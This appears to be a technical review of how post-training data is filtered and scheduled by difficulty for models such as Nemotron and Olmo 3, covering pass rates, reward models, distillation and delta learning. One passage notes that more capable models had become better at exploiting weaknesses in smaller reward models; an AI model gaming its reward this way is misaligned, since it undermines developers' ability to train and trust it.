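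The filter probably changed the mix of subjects, and Akter and colleagues report no random subset matched by subject to control for this. They average three runs of each evaluation with greedy decoding, but these runs give nearly the same answers and provide little information about variation between training runs.

A single attempt is also a rough measure of difficulty. If the small model solves a question half the time, the question is equally likely to get either label. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 25% chance of making the question look easy.

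### Cascade: dividing repair problems between SFT and reinforcement learning

Researchers can also use a pass rate to decide how a model should learn from a problem. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by SFT and then by reinforcement learning in one domain after another. In software repair, the model reads a bug report and the relevant files and writes a patch.

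To divide the repair problems between the two methods, they had DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, write eight patches for each problem. They scored how similar each patch's text was to the human fix, from 0 to 1, and counted a patch as good if it scored above 0.5. The table shows where four hypothetical problems would go.

| Similarity of the eight patches to the human fix | Use |
|---|---|
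| Five above 0.5 | SFT |
| Two above 0.5 | Reinforcement learning |
| One at 0.2, the rest at 0 | Reinforcement learning |
| All at 0 | Discarded |

Problems with at least four good patches went to SFT. Of the rest, those with at least one patch scoring above zero went to reinforcement learning. These rules covered three of the four source datasets. From the fourth and largest, Wang and colleagues put every patch with a similarity above 0.5 into SFT. That dataset supplied about 77,000 of the 127,000 repair examples.

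The division is plausible because SFT needs good answers to imitate, and R1 supplies them reliably on the easier problems. Reinforcement learning lets the model search for solutions to the harder problems, which R1 rarely solves. Keeping the two sets separate also prevents the model from earning rewards with answers it memorized during SFT.

But similarity to the human fix is an imperfect measure of correctness. Many bugs have several valid fixes, so a correct patch that takes another approach could score close to zero, while a patch that copies the human fix except for one wrong comparison could score close to 1. The count therefore measures how often R1 writes something like the human fix, which only partly reflects the problem's difficulty.

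The reason for removing easy problems from reinforcement learning is also different here. The reward was mostly a continuous similarity score from a language model, so 16 patches for the same problem would rarely get exactly the same reward, and easy problems would still have produced a gradient. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it could have turned tiny differences between good patches into large updates.

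Wang and colleagues didn't test the split. Their ablations for software repair varied the reward function and prompt length. When they used text similarity as the reward, setting values below 0.5 to zero raised the repair rate by 0.2 points in one setting and 0.4 in another. They conclude that low similarity is an unreliable signal, although gains this small could be noise. If they are right, a similarity barely above zero is weak evidence that a problem is solvable, yet it was enough to admit the problem to reinforcement learning.

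Reinforcement learning on the selected repair problems raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 39.6% to 43.1%. Wang and colleagues could have tested the split itself by randomly assigning the same problems to the two stages, keeping the number in each stage fixed.

### A pass rate depends on the model that measured it

All three projects measured difficulty with a different model from the one being trained. This can save compute, since eight attempts by LN-Super take much less than eight by LN-Ultra. But the scores then need adjusting for the model being trained.

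In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched problem difficulty to model size. They had R1 attempt each coding problem eight times and used the number of failures as its difficulty level. They discarded level 8, the problems R1 never solved. In the first stage, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on levels up to 5 and a 14-billion-parameter model on levels up to 7, including problems R1 had solved only once.

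Wang and colleagues removed a coding problem as too easy if a 7-billion-parameter model solved it in all eight attempts, and as too hard if DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed all eight. Using scores from other models is sensible here, because a stronger model will probably solve a problem that a weak one always solves, and a weaker model has little chance of solving one that a very strong model always fails. Such scores are less reliable between these extremes, because two models with the same average accuracy can fail on different problems.

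Even the model's own pass rates become outdated during training. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues therefore used the results of each pass over the data to choose problems for the next. They removed problems the model had always or never solved, then put back 10% of the failed ones and 1% of the solved ones, because the model might now solve some of the former and no longer solve some of the latter. About 90% of the training examples then gave a useful signal. This takes less compute than dynamic sampling because the attempts used to filter the problems have already served as training data.

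Chen and colleagues used a stricter cutoff late in mathematics training, removing problems the model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts, and they report a significant improvement. This cutoff removes problems the model solves half the time, which almost always produce groups with both correct and incorrect attempts. Any benefit must therefore come from concentrating on harder problems, not from avoiding groups in which every attempt gets the same score.

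### A zero may mean a wrong reference answer

A problem that a model never solves may be very hard, or its reference answer may be wrong. Chen and colleagues inspected mathematics problems that R1 consistently failed and often found ambiguous wording or errors introduced by scanning the text. They kept only problems where R1's most common answer over up to eight attempts was correct. This filter removes many faulty problems, but it also removes valid ones that R1 solves only occasionally.

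Filtering for difficulty without checking the reference answers raises the share of wrong ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a small model never matches those but solves 60% of the others. Keeping only the questions it fails leaves 5 faulty ones and 38 good ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 12%. The CrossThink filter carries this risk. A curriculum that leaves never-solved questions until last, as Llama-Nemotron's apparently did, would also concentrate faulty questions in the final batches.

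Some problems that a model never solves are still worth keeping. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, a model solved over ten problems that its starting version had failed in all 128 attempts. This happened on each of two versions of a coding benchmark. The starting model may still have had some chance of solving them, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

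Studies disagree on how much wrong reference answers harm training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong annotations rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well with 60% wrong answers but not with 90%. The second experiment altered numbers at random, so a model's attempts would rarely match the wrong answers. Most groups of attempts at those problems probably had no successes and so no effect on the model, which would explain the tolerance. Wrong answers that match a model's common mistakes should do more harm, because they reward those mistakes.

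The most direct evidence on never-solved problems comes from software. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with hidden tests. Two language models searched for tests that might reject a correct fix, and a test counted as faulty only if it did reject an alternative fix that followed the issue. In a training sample of 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model had failed 77 in all eight attempts. Of these, 74% had a faulty test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. In one case, adding a single missing requirement to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

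Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds for each. Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on original tasks of matched difficulty. Replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved gave no average gain over the original set.

The difference comes from how GRPO uses rewards. Faulty tasks that the model never solves waste compute but almost never change the model, whereas those it sometimes solves reinforce fixes that happen to match details missing from the issue. These sometimes-solved faulty tasks supplied a fifth of the groups that produced a gradient, and a filter that removes only tasks with a zero pass rate keeps all of them.

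## Nemotron 3: measured difficulty across many training environments

Nvidia designed the Nemotron 3 models mainly to act as agents that carry out long tasks with tools. To train them, it extended pass-rate selection from mathematics and code to many other kinds of task, such as searching documents and handling customer requests. Each kind has its own environment, which supplies the tasks, the tools, and a program or judge that rewards the model's attempts. Nvidia released Nano in December 2025, Super in March 2026, Ultra in June 2026, and Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning in October 2026.

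### Filtering SFT data for agents

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one filter for all of the SFT data, over 18 million examples. Structural checks first remove malformed examples, such as conversations with tool calls but no tool definitions. The filter then removes reasoning traces that keep repeating the same run of words, which Nvidia calls a strong sign of low-quality reasoning. Finally, it removes traces in which a teacher model took a political or nationalistic side, using phrases such as "our values". Nvidia doesn't report what share of traces was removed or how removing them affected the trained model.

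A trace can pass all these checks even if the agent failed at its task, so Nvidia added checks for particular kinds of data.

| Model | Data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | Formal proofs | The Lean compiler must accept the proof |
| Nano | Precise instructions | A program checks every turn, then a judge removes answers that comply only superficially |
| Super | Database queries | Syntax validators and five LLM judges |
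| Super | Customer service | A judge rates both the outcome and the steps |
| Ultra | Software repair | Rules about how the agent worked |
| 3.5 Super | Reasoning | The response must have at least 5,000 tokens |

For the customer-service data, Nvidia applied a rule from reinforcement learning (RL) to SFT. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using language models to play the agent, the customer and the company's software, with 16 simulations of each scenario. Nvidia kept the successful conversations but dropped any scenario in which all 16 simulations succeeded or all 16 failed. Scenarios that always failed had no successful conversations to keep, so the rule's only effect was to discard 16 good conversations from each scenario that always succeeded. Identical results can leave RL without a gradient, but SFT doesn't have that problem. The pass rate also measures difficulty for the teacher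 models. A scenario they handle 95% of the time has a 44% chance of producing 16 successes, but it could still be hard for Super.

The rules for software repair are meant to exclude bug fixes made in ways a model shouldn't copy. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting an agent's work, including forbidden git commands, endless cycles of editing and testing, debugging statements left in the code, and edits made without running any tests. The list doesn't include failing the hidden tests, so a tidy but wrong fix could be kept unless Nvidia checked for correctness separately.

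Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) sets a 5,000-token minimum, treating length as a sign of well-developed reasoning. This filter also removes short, correct solutions, and probably removes more of them when the teacher is concise. Nvidia had just switched its main reasoning teacher from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3, whose reasoning it describes as more concise. The model kept improving over several passes through the new data, whereas one pass had been nearly enough for Ultra. Nvidia suggests that dense reasoning takes longer to learn. Another possible reason is that the length filter left fewer examples, so the model needed more passes to get the same amount of training.

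The best-documented filter detects benchmark questions that have leaked into the training data. Nvidia tested it on over 10,000 disguised versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of harmless examples. The filter's LLM judge caught 87.5% of the disguised questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one harmless example. The filter removed 20,671 examples from the real data, about 0.09%. Nvidia reports no comparable test for its quality filters.

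### Nano: a separate schedule for each domain

Nano's reinforcement learning data contained about 350,000 tasks, ranging from 135,000 multiple-choice questions to 690 office tasks. Nvidia used them as follows:

1. The SFT model attempted every task, and Nvidia recorded its pass rates.
2. Nvidia dropped tasks with a pass rate of 100%.
3. It gave each domain a fixed share of every batch. Within each domain, it sampled tasks around a target pass rate that fell steadily during training, using the bell-curve method from Llama-Nemotron.
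4. When progress stalled, it measured the pass rates again with the best checkpoint so far and built a new schedule.

The fixed shares keep the mix of subjects steady from batch to batch. If the SFT model solved most instruction-following tasks but few mathematics problems, a single schedule for the whole pool would fill the early batches with instruction-following tasks and the late ones with mathematics.

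For Llama-Nemotron, Nvidia measured difficulty with a smaller model and dropped questions with a pass rate of 75% or more. Nano's rule suits GRPO better because it measures difficulty with the model about to be trained and removes only tasks that would probably produce no gradient. As with Llama-Nemotron, Nvidia mentions no lower cutoff, so tasks with wrong reference answers could collect at the end of the schedule.

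Measuring pass rates again accounts for what the model has learned. Suppose the SFT model solves a task 25% of the time and training on other tasks raises this to 90%. The original schedule still places the task among the hard ones, although the model would now succeed on every attempt in 19% of groups of 16. A new profile would move it to the early batches. But profiling takes a lot of compute, since eight attempts at each of 350,000 tasks would be 2.8 million attempts, as many as Nano makes in about 1,370 training steps. Nvidia reports no run that continued with the old schedule, so the benefit of the second profile is unknown.

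Nvidia compared the curriculum with random sampling. Both runs started from an intermediate SFT checkpoint and used the same mix of domains. Nvidia interprets the curves as showing that learning was stable across several domains with the curriculum, and that random sampling biased the model towards easy tasks and kept it from learning harder ones. Nvidia doesn't state the size of the gap or mention repeat runs.

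Keeping the domain mix fixed makes this a better comparison than most, but the curriculum may have changed which tasks the model saw as well as their order. With 128 tasks per step, a run needs about 2,700 steps to use the whole pool. In a shorter run, if 60% of a domain's tasks have pass rates above 70%, random sampling gives these easy tasks about 60% of the domain's samples. A narrow bell curve whose target pass rate falls from 90% to 10% gives them only about a quarter. The curriculum might then produce better results because it includes more hard tasks, even if the order doesn't matter. Training on the curriculum's tasks in shuffled order would have separated the two effects.

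The comparison is also limited evidence about the released model because it started from an intermediate checkpoint. That checkpoint probably fails more of the hard tasks than the final SFT model does, so it may benefit more from postponing them.

### Super and Ultra: from whole tasks to single turns

For Super, Nvidia used the same approach across 21 environments and 37 datasets. For long agent tasks, it used PivotRL instead, because each attempt can take many turns and a pass rate for the whole task doesn't show which turns are difficult. PivotRL starts from a recorded expert solution and trains the model on single turns within it. The model proposes the next action and earns a reward if it is similar to the expert's. PivotRL concentrates on turns where the model is uncertain what to do.

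For example, if a recorded solution has 30 turns and the model always matches the expert on 20 of them, never on 4 and sometimes on 6, only those 6 will give groups with both successes and failures. This applies the idea of filtering tasks by pass rate to individual turns. Nvidia says the method made its agent training much more efficient without the losses in other domains that SFT often causes, but gives no figures. One risk is that the model gets no credit for a good action that differs from the expert's.

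### Why an average reward can mislead

For Ultra and Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia calls the measurement before training "reward profiling" but doesn't define the term. Judging by Nano's procedure, it probably means having the starting model attempt each task several times and recording its rewards.

When every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the pass rate p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the average determines the variance. When a task gives partial credit, attempts can have the same average reward but different variances.

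A reward from a November 2026 study illustrates the problem. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained the model separately on five datasets built by their company, Surge AI. For tasks with many written criteria, they used the reward

(c + 0.5a) / 1.5

where c is the share of criteria met, and a is 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, meeting nine earns 0.60 and meeting all ten earns 1.00. Now take two tasks with an average reward of 0.60. On one, every attempt meets nine criteria. On the other, half the attempts meet all ten and half meet three, which earns 0.20. The first task gives GRPO no gradient, while the second gives a strong one. A useful profile would have to record the spread of rewards as well as the average, and Nvidia doesn't say whether its profiles do.

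Mehta and Chen dealt with this during training by dropping groups whose attempts all earned the same reward. They also didn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward led to small updates. Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points on their twelve main benchmarks, although the 95% interval for one included zero. They compared each trained model with the untrained starting model, so their results show that training on the tasks helped, but not whether choosing tasks by difficulty would have helped more.

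### Generative reward models for open-ended answers

Many requests have no reference answer to check against, so Nvidia trained a generative reward model to score the responses. The model writes out its reasoning before giving scores. It works much like an LLM judge, but it is trained for the task.

For Nano, Nvidia started from a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. The reward model reads a conversation and two answers, then rates the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking from 1, meaning the first answer is far better, to 6, meaning the second is. Nvidia trained it by GRPO with the reward

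R = −10f − |h₁ − h₁\*| − |h₂ − h₂\*| − |q − q\*|

Here f is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, h₁ and h₂ are the predicted helpfulness ratings, q is the predicted ranking, and the asterisks mark the correct labels. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2.

During Nano's training, this model scored 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with the next, which took 16. An answer's score is the average of its ratings from two comparisons, one where it was shown first and one where it was shown second. This helps cancel any preference for a position, but the score can still depend on the answer's neighbours.

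If two answers get the same helpfulness rating, Nvidia adds 3.5 − q to the first and subtracts it from the second, where q is the preference ranking. For example, if both answers are rated 4 and the ranking is 3, a slight preference for the first, the ratings become 4.5 and 3.5, a full level of helpfulness apart. Slight preferences can therefore have a large influence on training, although reward models are often least reliable on close pairs.

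Nano's reasoning also grew longer during this stage, so Nvidia adjusted the scores for length. A response with the shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer in its group could gain up to 2 points relative to the longest one. Half of that was a bonus that required a quality score in roughly the top fifth of the group. Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

The table shows how Nvidia changed the method in later models.

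| Model | Reward model | How it scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Super | Based on Qwen3 | Followed written principles, for example on safety |
| Ultra | Based on Ultra's own SFT model | Scored each principle, then gave an overall score that served as the reward |
| 3.5 Super | A version of Ultra's trained to reason more briefly | Compared every answer with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B and averaged the scores for each criterion |

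Nvidia built a larger reward model for Ultra because more capable models had become better at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models. The new reward model also came from the same family as the model it trained, which Malik and colleagues had found important for PPO with conventional reward models. Nvidia could now change the reward model's criteria by editing its principles, without retraining it.

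Nemotron 3.5 compares all 16 answers with the same Gemma answer, so their scores no longer depend on neighbouring answers. But if the Gemma answer is much worse than all 16, they may all get similar high scores, which would leave the model little to learn from. Nvidia doesn't report testing these changes separately. For Nano, it relied on earlier studies for the claim that generative reward models generalize better than conventional ones.

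### What scoring does when Ultra learns from teachers

As Nvidia added environments, each one got fewer places in a batch. For Ultra, it therefore trained more than ten specialist teachers and combined their skills through on-policy distillation. Ultra writes a response, and the teacher for that domain assigns a probability to each token. The advantage of a token is

A = log p_teacher − log p_student

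If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and Ultra gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and Ultra 0.4, the advantage is −1.39.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A problem that Ultra always solves can still be useful if the teacher would solve it differently, so the main reason to filter by pass rate no longer applies. Groups of responses are also unnecessary, since Nvidia used one response per prompt and found no benefit from more.

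However, some prompts are unsuitable for distillation too, because a teacher can give useful guidance only on responses fairly close to its own. Nvidia found that Ultra closed 90% of the gap to its teacher on a customer-service benchmark but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nvidia believes this is because Ultra rarely produced the kind of reasoning its teacher had learned from extra data. Results from adding a short round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation partly support this explanation. The final score rose from 35.3 to 46.7 on office tasks, but only from 26.3 to 26.7 on Humanity's Last Exam. A measure of how closely the two models' responses overlap might be more useful than a pass rate for selecting distillation prompts.

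Nvidia still used difficulty scores when training the teachers. For the terminal teacher, it measured difficulty again whenever accuracy stopped rising. For the coding teacher, it removed problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, which left 3,500. Reinforcement learning on these raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points. The gain exceeds the 1-point range Nvidia treats as noise, but we can't tell how much the filter contributed without a run on the unfiltered problems.

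For science questions, Nvidia generated 4 solutions to most problems and 16 to the more difficult ones. If it kept only the correct solutions, the extra attempts would stop easy problems from dominating the SFT data. A problem solved 80% of the time would supply about 3 correct solutions from 4 attempts, and a problem solved 20% of the time would supply about 3 from 16.

### Nemotron 3.5: routing questions by difficulty

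Nemotron 3.5 Super went through a similar process, while the smaller Lightning skipped distillation. Nvidia profiled the reinforcement learning data before training and also used difficulty to assign each question to a stage.

Nvidia measured the difficulty of questions about companies' financial filings. A teacher model wrote the questions from the filings, and Nvidia checked that they had good answers by voting among several answers and using a model to pick the best candidate. Teacher models then solved the validated questions again with the same search tools that the trained model would use. Nvidia split the questions between SFT and reinforcement learning "according to their measured difficulty".

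Nvidia doesn't give the cutoff or say which stage got the harder questions. In Nemotron-Cascade, it had sent the easier repair problems to SFT, and the same reasoning applies to the finance questions. They also had verified solutions, which are a better basis for judging difficulty than a patch's similarity to a human fix. But Nvidia describes this routing only for finance and doesn't compare it with random assignment.

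For a teacher that uses image tools, such as zooming and cropping, Nvidia kept questions that were nearly impossible to answer without the tools. This filter favors questions that need the tools, but it would also keep questions with wrong reference answers. Measuring the pass rate with the tools as well would expose many of these.

Nvidia measured the difficulty of the agent teacher's tasks with the checkpoint that teacher started from, so the scores were current when training began. The reasoning teacher's curriculum had 25,600 examples, enough for 100 updates, but Nvidia chose the checkpoint from update 80 as the teacher. If the curriculum ran from easy to hard, that checkpoint had not been trained on the hardest fifth of the examples.

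### What outsiders can reproduce

Nvidia has released much more than Meta did for Llama. For Nano, it published the base and final models, most of the SFT data, reinforcement learning data, its training software and the reward model. It also released reward models for Super and Ultra, and most of Super's training environments, so outsiders can measure pass rates on many of the same tasks and score open-ended answers with the same reward models.

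Outside researchers can't fully test the SFT filters because the released training data contains only the examples that passed. Without the rejected examples, they can't compare the filtered data with a random sample of the original pool. The lists of released models also leave out Ultra's specialist teachers, so anyone repeating the distillation would first have to train replacements.

The curriculum comparison is the easiest of the important results to check. Nvidia doesn't list the SFT checkpoint it used to profile Nano's tasks among its releases, but outsiders can train a similar one from the base model. Repeating the full SFT run would take up to about 215 billion tokens, but a shorter run should be enough because Nvidia's own comparison started from an intermediate checkpoint. From the new checkpoint, a team could train separately on the curriculum, on the same tasks in shuffled order,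 and on a random sample with the same mix of domains, using several seeds for each. The team would have to take the width of the bell curve and the target pass rates from the released code or choose them itself, because Nvidia's description of the method doesn't give them.

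## Olmo 3: pairs from strong and weak models, and filtering by pass rate

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes a reasoning trace before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. For two earlier models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Ai2 had used an LLM judge to choose the preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that relies much less on judging individual answers. For most of Think's preference data, the only measure of an answer's quality is the size of the model that wrote it. For reinforcement learning, the team measured pass rates. Ai2 released all the post-training data, called Dolci, along with the filtering scripts and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders could test some of these choices.

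### Light filters on reasoning data

The SFT data for Think contains about 2.27 million examples. Ai2 took the prompts largely from public collections, and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the traces. The team then filtered the examples in several ways:

- **Source:** it dropped prompts with unclear or non-commercial licences.
- **Format:** it removed empty answers and truncated traces, after regenerating many of the truncated ones with a higher length limit.
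- **Correctness:** programs checked answers to precise instructions, and code had to pass tests written by GPT-4.1.
- **Safety and topic:** it removed chats that a dataset's own labels marked as unsafe. A topic classifier found requests that didn't suit the model, such as requests for images, and the team removed or reduced these.
- **Identity:** it removed mentions of other developers and of knowledge cutoff dates.
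- **Repetition:** it removed traces that repeated a sentence or paragraph at least 10 times, or a phrase at least 50 times.
- **Language:** it removed responses with 5% or more Chinese characters.

Each phase removed 0 to 1% of most sources. The totals below, added up from the published counts, show that losses were uneven across sources. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenThoughts3 is a public set of reasoning problems with traces.

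| Source | Examples before | Examples after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 1,160,972 | 3.3% |
| Precise instructions, answered by QwQ | 286,003 | 135,851 | 52.5% |
| WildChat, prompts used in Tülu 3 | 57,407 | 45,917 | 20.0% |
| WildChat, new prompts | 74,997 | 36,417 | 51.4% |
| Nine other sources | 1,415,741 | 1,412,283 | 0.2% |

The percentages that Ettinger and colleagues give for examples removed from the precise instructions add up to only about 2%. The rest of the removed examples were probably answers that failed the program check. If so, that check, the only filter that tested whether QwQ had followed the prompt, removed more examples than all the others combined.

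The low rates elsewhere show that strong models rarely produce the faults these filters detect, but they are little evidence that the answers are right. Some sources had also passed a check before the counting began, including the code, which had passed its tests. The published counts show no removals for wrong answers in OpenThoughts3, which supplies about 40% of the final mix, and a well-formatted solution with a mistake would pass every other filter. Ettinger and colleagues describe no quality or difficulty score for the SFT examples beyond these checks.

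Olmo 3 reports no ablation of any filter either. To judge the filtering, the team wrote a set of test prompts and read the model's answers, and the paper says the topic filter improved the model's behaviour "qualitatively". That is a reasonable way to test a filter that removes one example in 500, because benchmark averages would hardly move. Such a filter is meant to prevent particular embarrassments, such as the model saying that another company made it. But the cuts to WildChat were large enough that the team could have tested them properly, by comparing them with a random cut of the same size.

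The team did run ablations on the sources, starting with 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which gave an average score of 39.2, and adding up to 100,000 examples from one source at a time. Adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of verified reasoning problems, raised the average to 47.3, though some of the gain may have come from quantity, since each addition could double the amount of data. One ablation kept the amount of data more comparable by replacing the code in the base mix with Ai2's own Python problems, whose solutions had passed tests. The average fell to 36.9, and the two coding benchmarks moved in opposite directions. The checked set wasn't clearly better than the code it replaced, though the problems differed too. Ai2 still used it as the largest source of code.

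### Model size in place of a judge

For Tülu 3, Ai2 gathered answers from many models and had a judge rank them. It couldn't easily do this for Olmo 3 Think because few open models publish their reasoning traces, so it used delta learning instead. For every prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. The team filtered the chosen answers the same way as the SFT data but left the rejected ones unfiltered, since a faulty rejected answer may make the contrast more useful.

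Ettinger and colleagues compared two ways of using this data on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. One run continued SFT on the chosen answers alone, and the other applied DPO to the pairs.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, writer of chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, writer of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
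| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered scores on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised scores on seven, mostly in reasoning, mathematics and code, but lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points.

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that imitating the chosen answers didn't help because they were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. That is hard to reconcile with the first row, where the model that wrote them scores 13 points above Olmo. The extra SFT may also have used too high a learning rate, or pulled the model towards a different style of reasoning without enough examples to learn it well. Ettinger and colleagues don't describe a search over settings for this run. The comparison shows that the pairs helped where this attempt at imitation failed,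 but not that imitation could no longer help. It also uses only one model to write the rejected answers, so it can't show how weak that model needs to be.

The advantage of DPO lasted through reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with DPO averaged 74.1 and the model trained without it averaged 71.9. Each model was evaluated once.

### Learning from two weak answers

The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which shares several authors with Olmo 3. In it, Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it could write itself.

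The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and went far past the number in either answer of a pair. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged.

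Geng and colleagues then tried to replace Tülu 3's preference data. They kept its 271,000 prompts and 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but used small models from one family to write both answers to each prompt.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

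The best weak pair matched Tülu 3's data, whose GPT-4o annotations had cost about $10,000, although the model that wrote the pair's chosen answers averaged only 57.5. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same weak pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave 62.9, no measurable improvement over always choosing the larger model's answer. The recipe also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, with 55.0 against 54.8.

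To find out what makes a pair useful, they built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap in average score grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained, but helped little after that, so Tülu 3's expensive answers were better than they needed to be.

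Two datasets made the 8-billion-parameter model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. Even the rejected answers were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model could write, so DPO may have taught it to avoid good behaviour.

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it labels a random point by which side of a boundary the point falls on. Its accuracy is 1 − φ/π, where φ is the angle between its direction and the true one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is more accurate, part of that movement is towards the true direction. The rest comes from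 the teachers' errors, which in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly unrelated to the student's own. Training therefore improves the student at first but harms it if continued too long.

The improvement that the proof guarantees can be small. Suppose the student is 79.5% accurate and the teachers are 66.7% and 59.7% accurate. If the teachers' errors are uncorrelated, the student reaches only 79.6% at the best stopping point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of them cancel in the difference between the teachers, and the student reaches 80.4%. This favors taking both teachers from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues and Ai2 did.

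### When one pair of models isn't enough

However, two models also differ in ways unrelated to quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues tested delta learning on the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B. The model's original preference data contained answers from many models, ranked by an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. They repeated this with several pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

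| Benchmark | After SFT | Change with the original data | Average change with single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.63 | +7.79 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 26.93 | +4.53 | +0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 14.60 | +0.60 | −1.12 |
| GSM8K | 51.86 | +6.29 | +0.50 |
| Average | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 |

Single pairs also did worse than the original data on six other models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the small size of OLMo 2 1B doesn't explain the result.

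Curci and colleagues blame shortcuts. If the model that writes the chosen answers shows some feature of style in a share p₊ of its answers, and the other model shows it in a share p₋, then guessing the chosen answer from that feature alone succeeds with probability

1/2 + |p₊ − p₋|/2

If the larger model uses bold headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models and a judge, the answer with headings is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the shortcut mostly disappears. Geng and colleagues' heading experiment shows what DPO can do with a feature that reliably separates the two answers.

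The pairs do contain shortcuts. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but training on them still gave poor results. For one OLMo 2 model pair, a simple classifier that saw only formatting features of answers to mathematics problems scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected answers, where guessing would score 50%. For another pair of models, it scored 100%.

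It is less certain that the shortcuts caused the poor results. As further evidence, Curci and colleagues point out that models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately on single pairs, without improving on the benchmarks. They attribute the extra accuracy to style because they assume the gap in quality was the same in both datasets, but only the prompts were the same. Answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model may differ more in quality than two answers from a mixed pool. Some of the pairs were also poor choices for a 1-billion-parameter student. For example, Gemma 2 27B over 9B resembles the pairings that harmed the student in Geng and colleagues' experiments, where both models that produced the answers were far stronger than the student.

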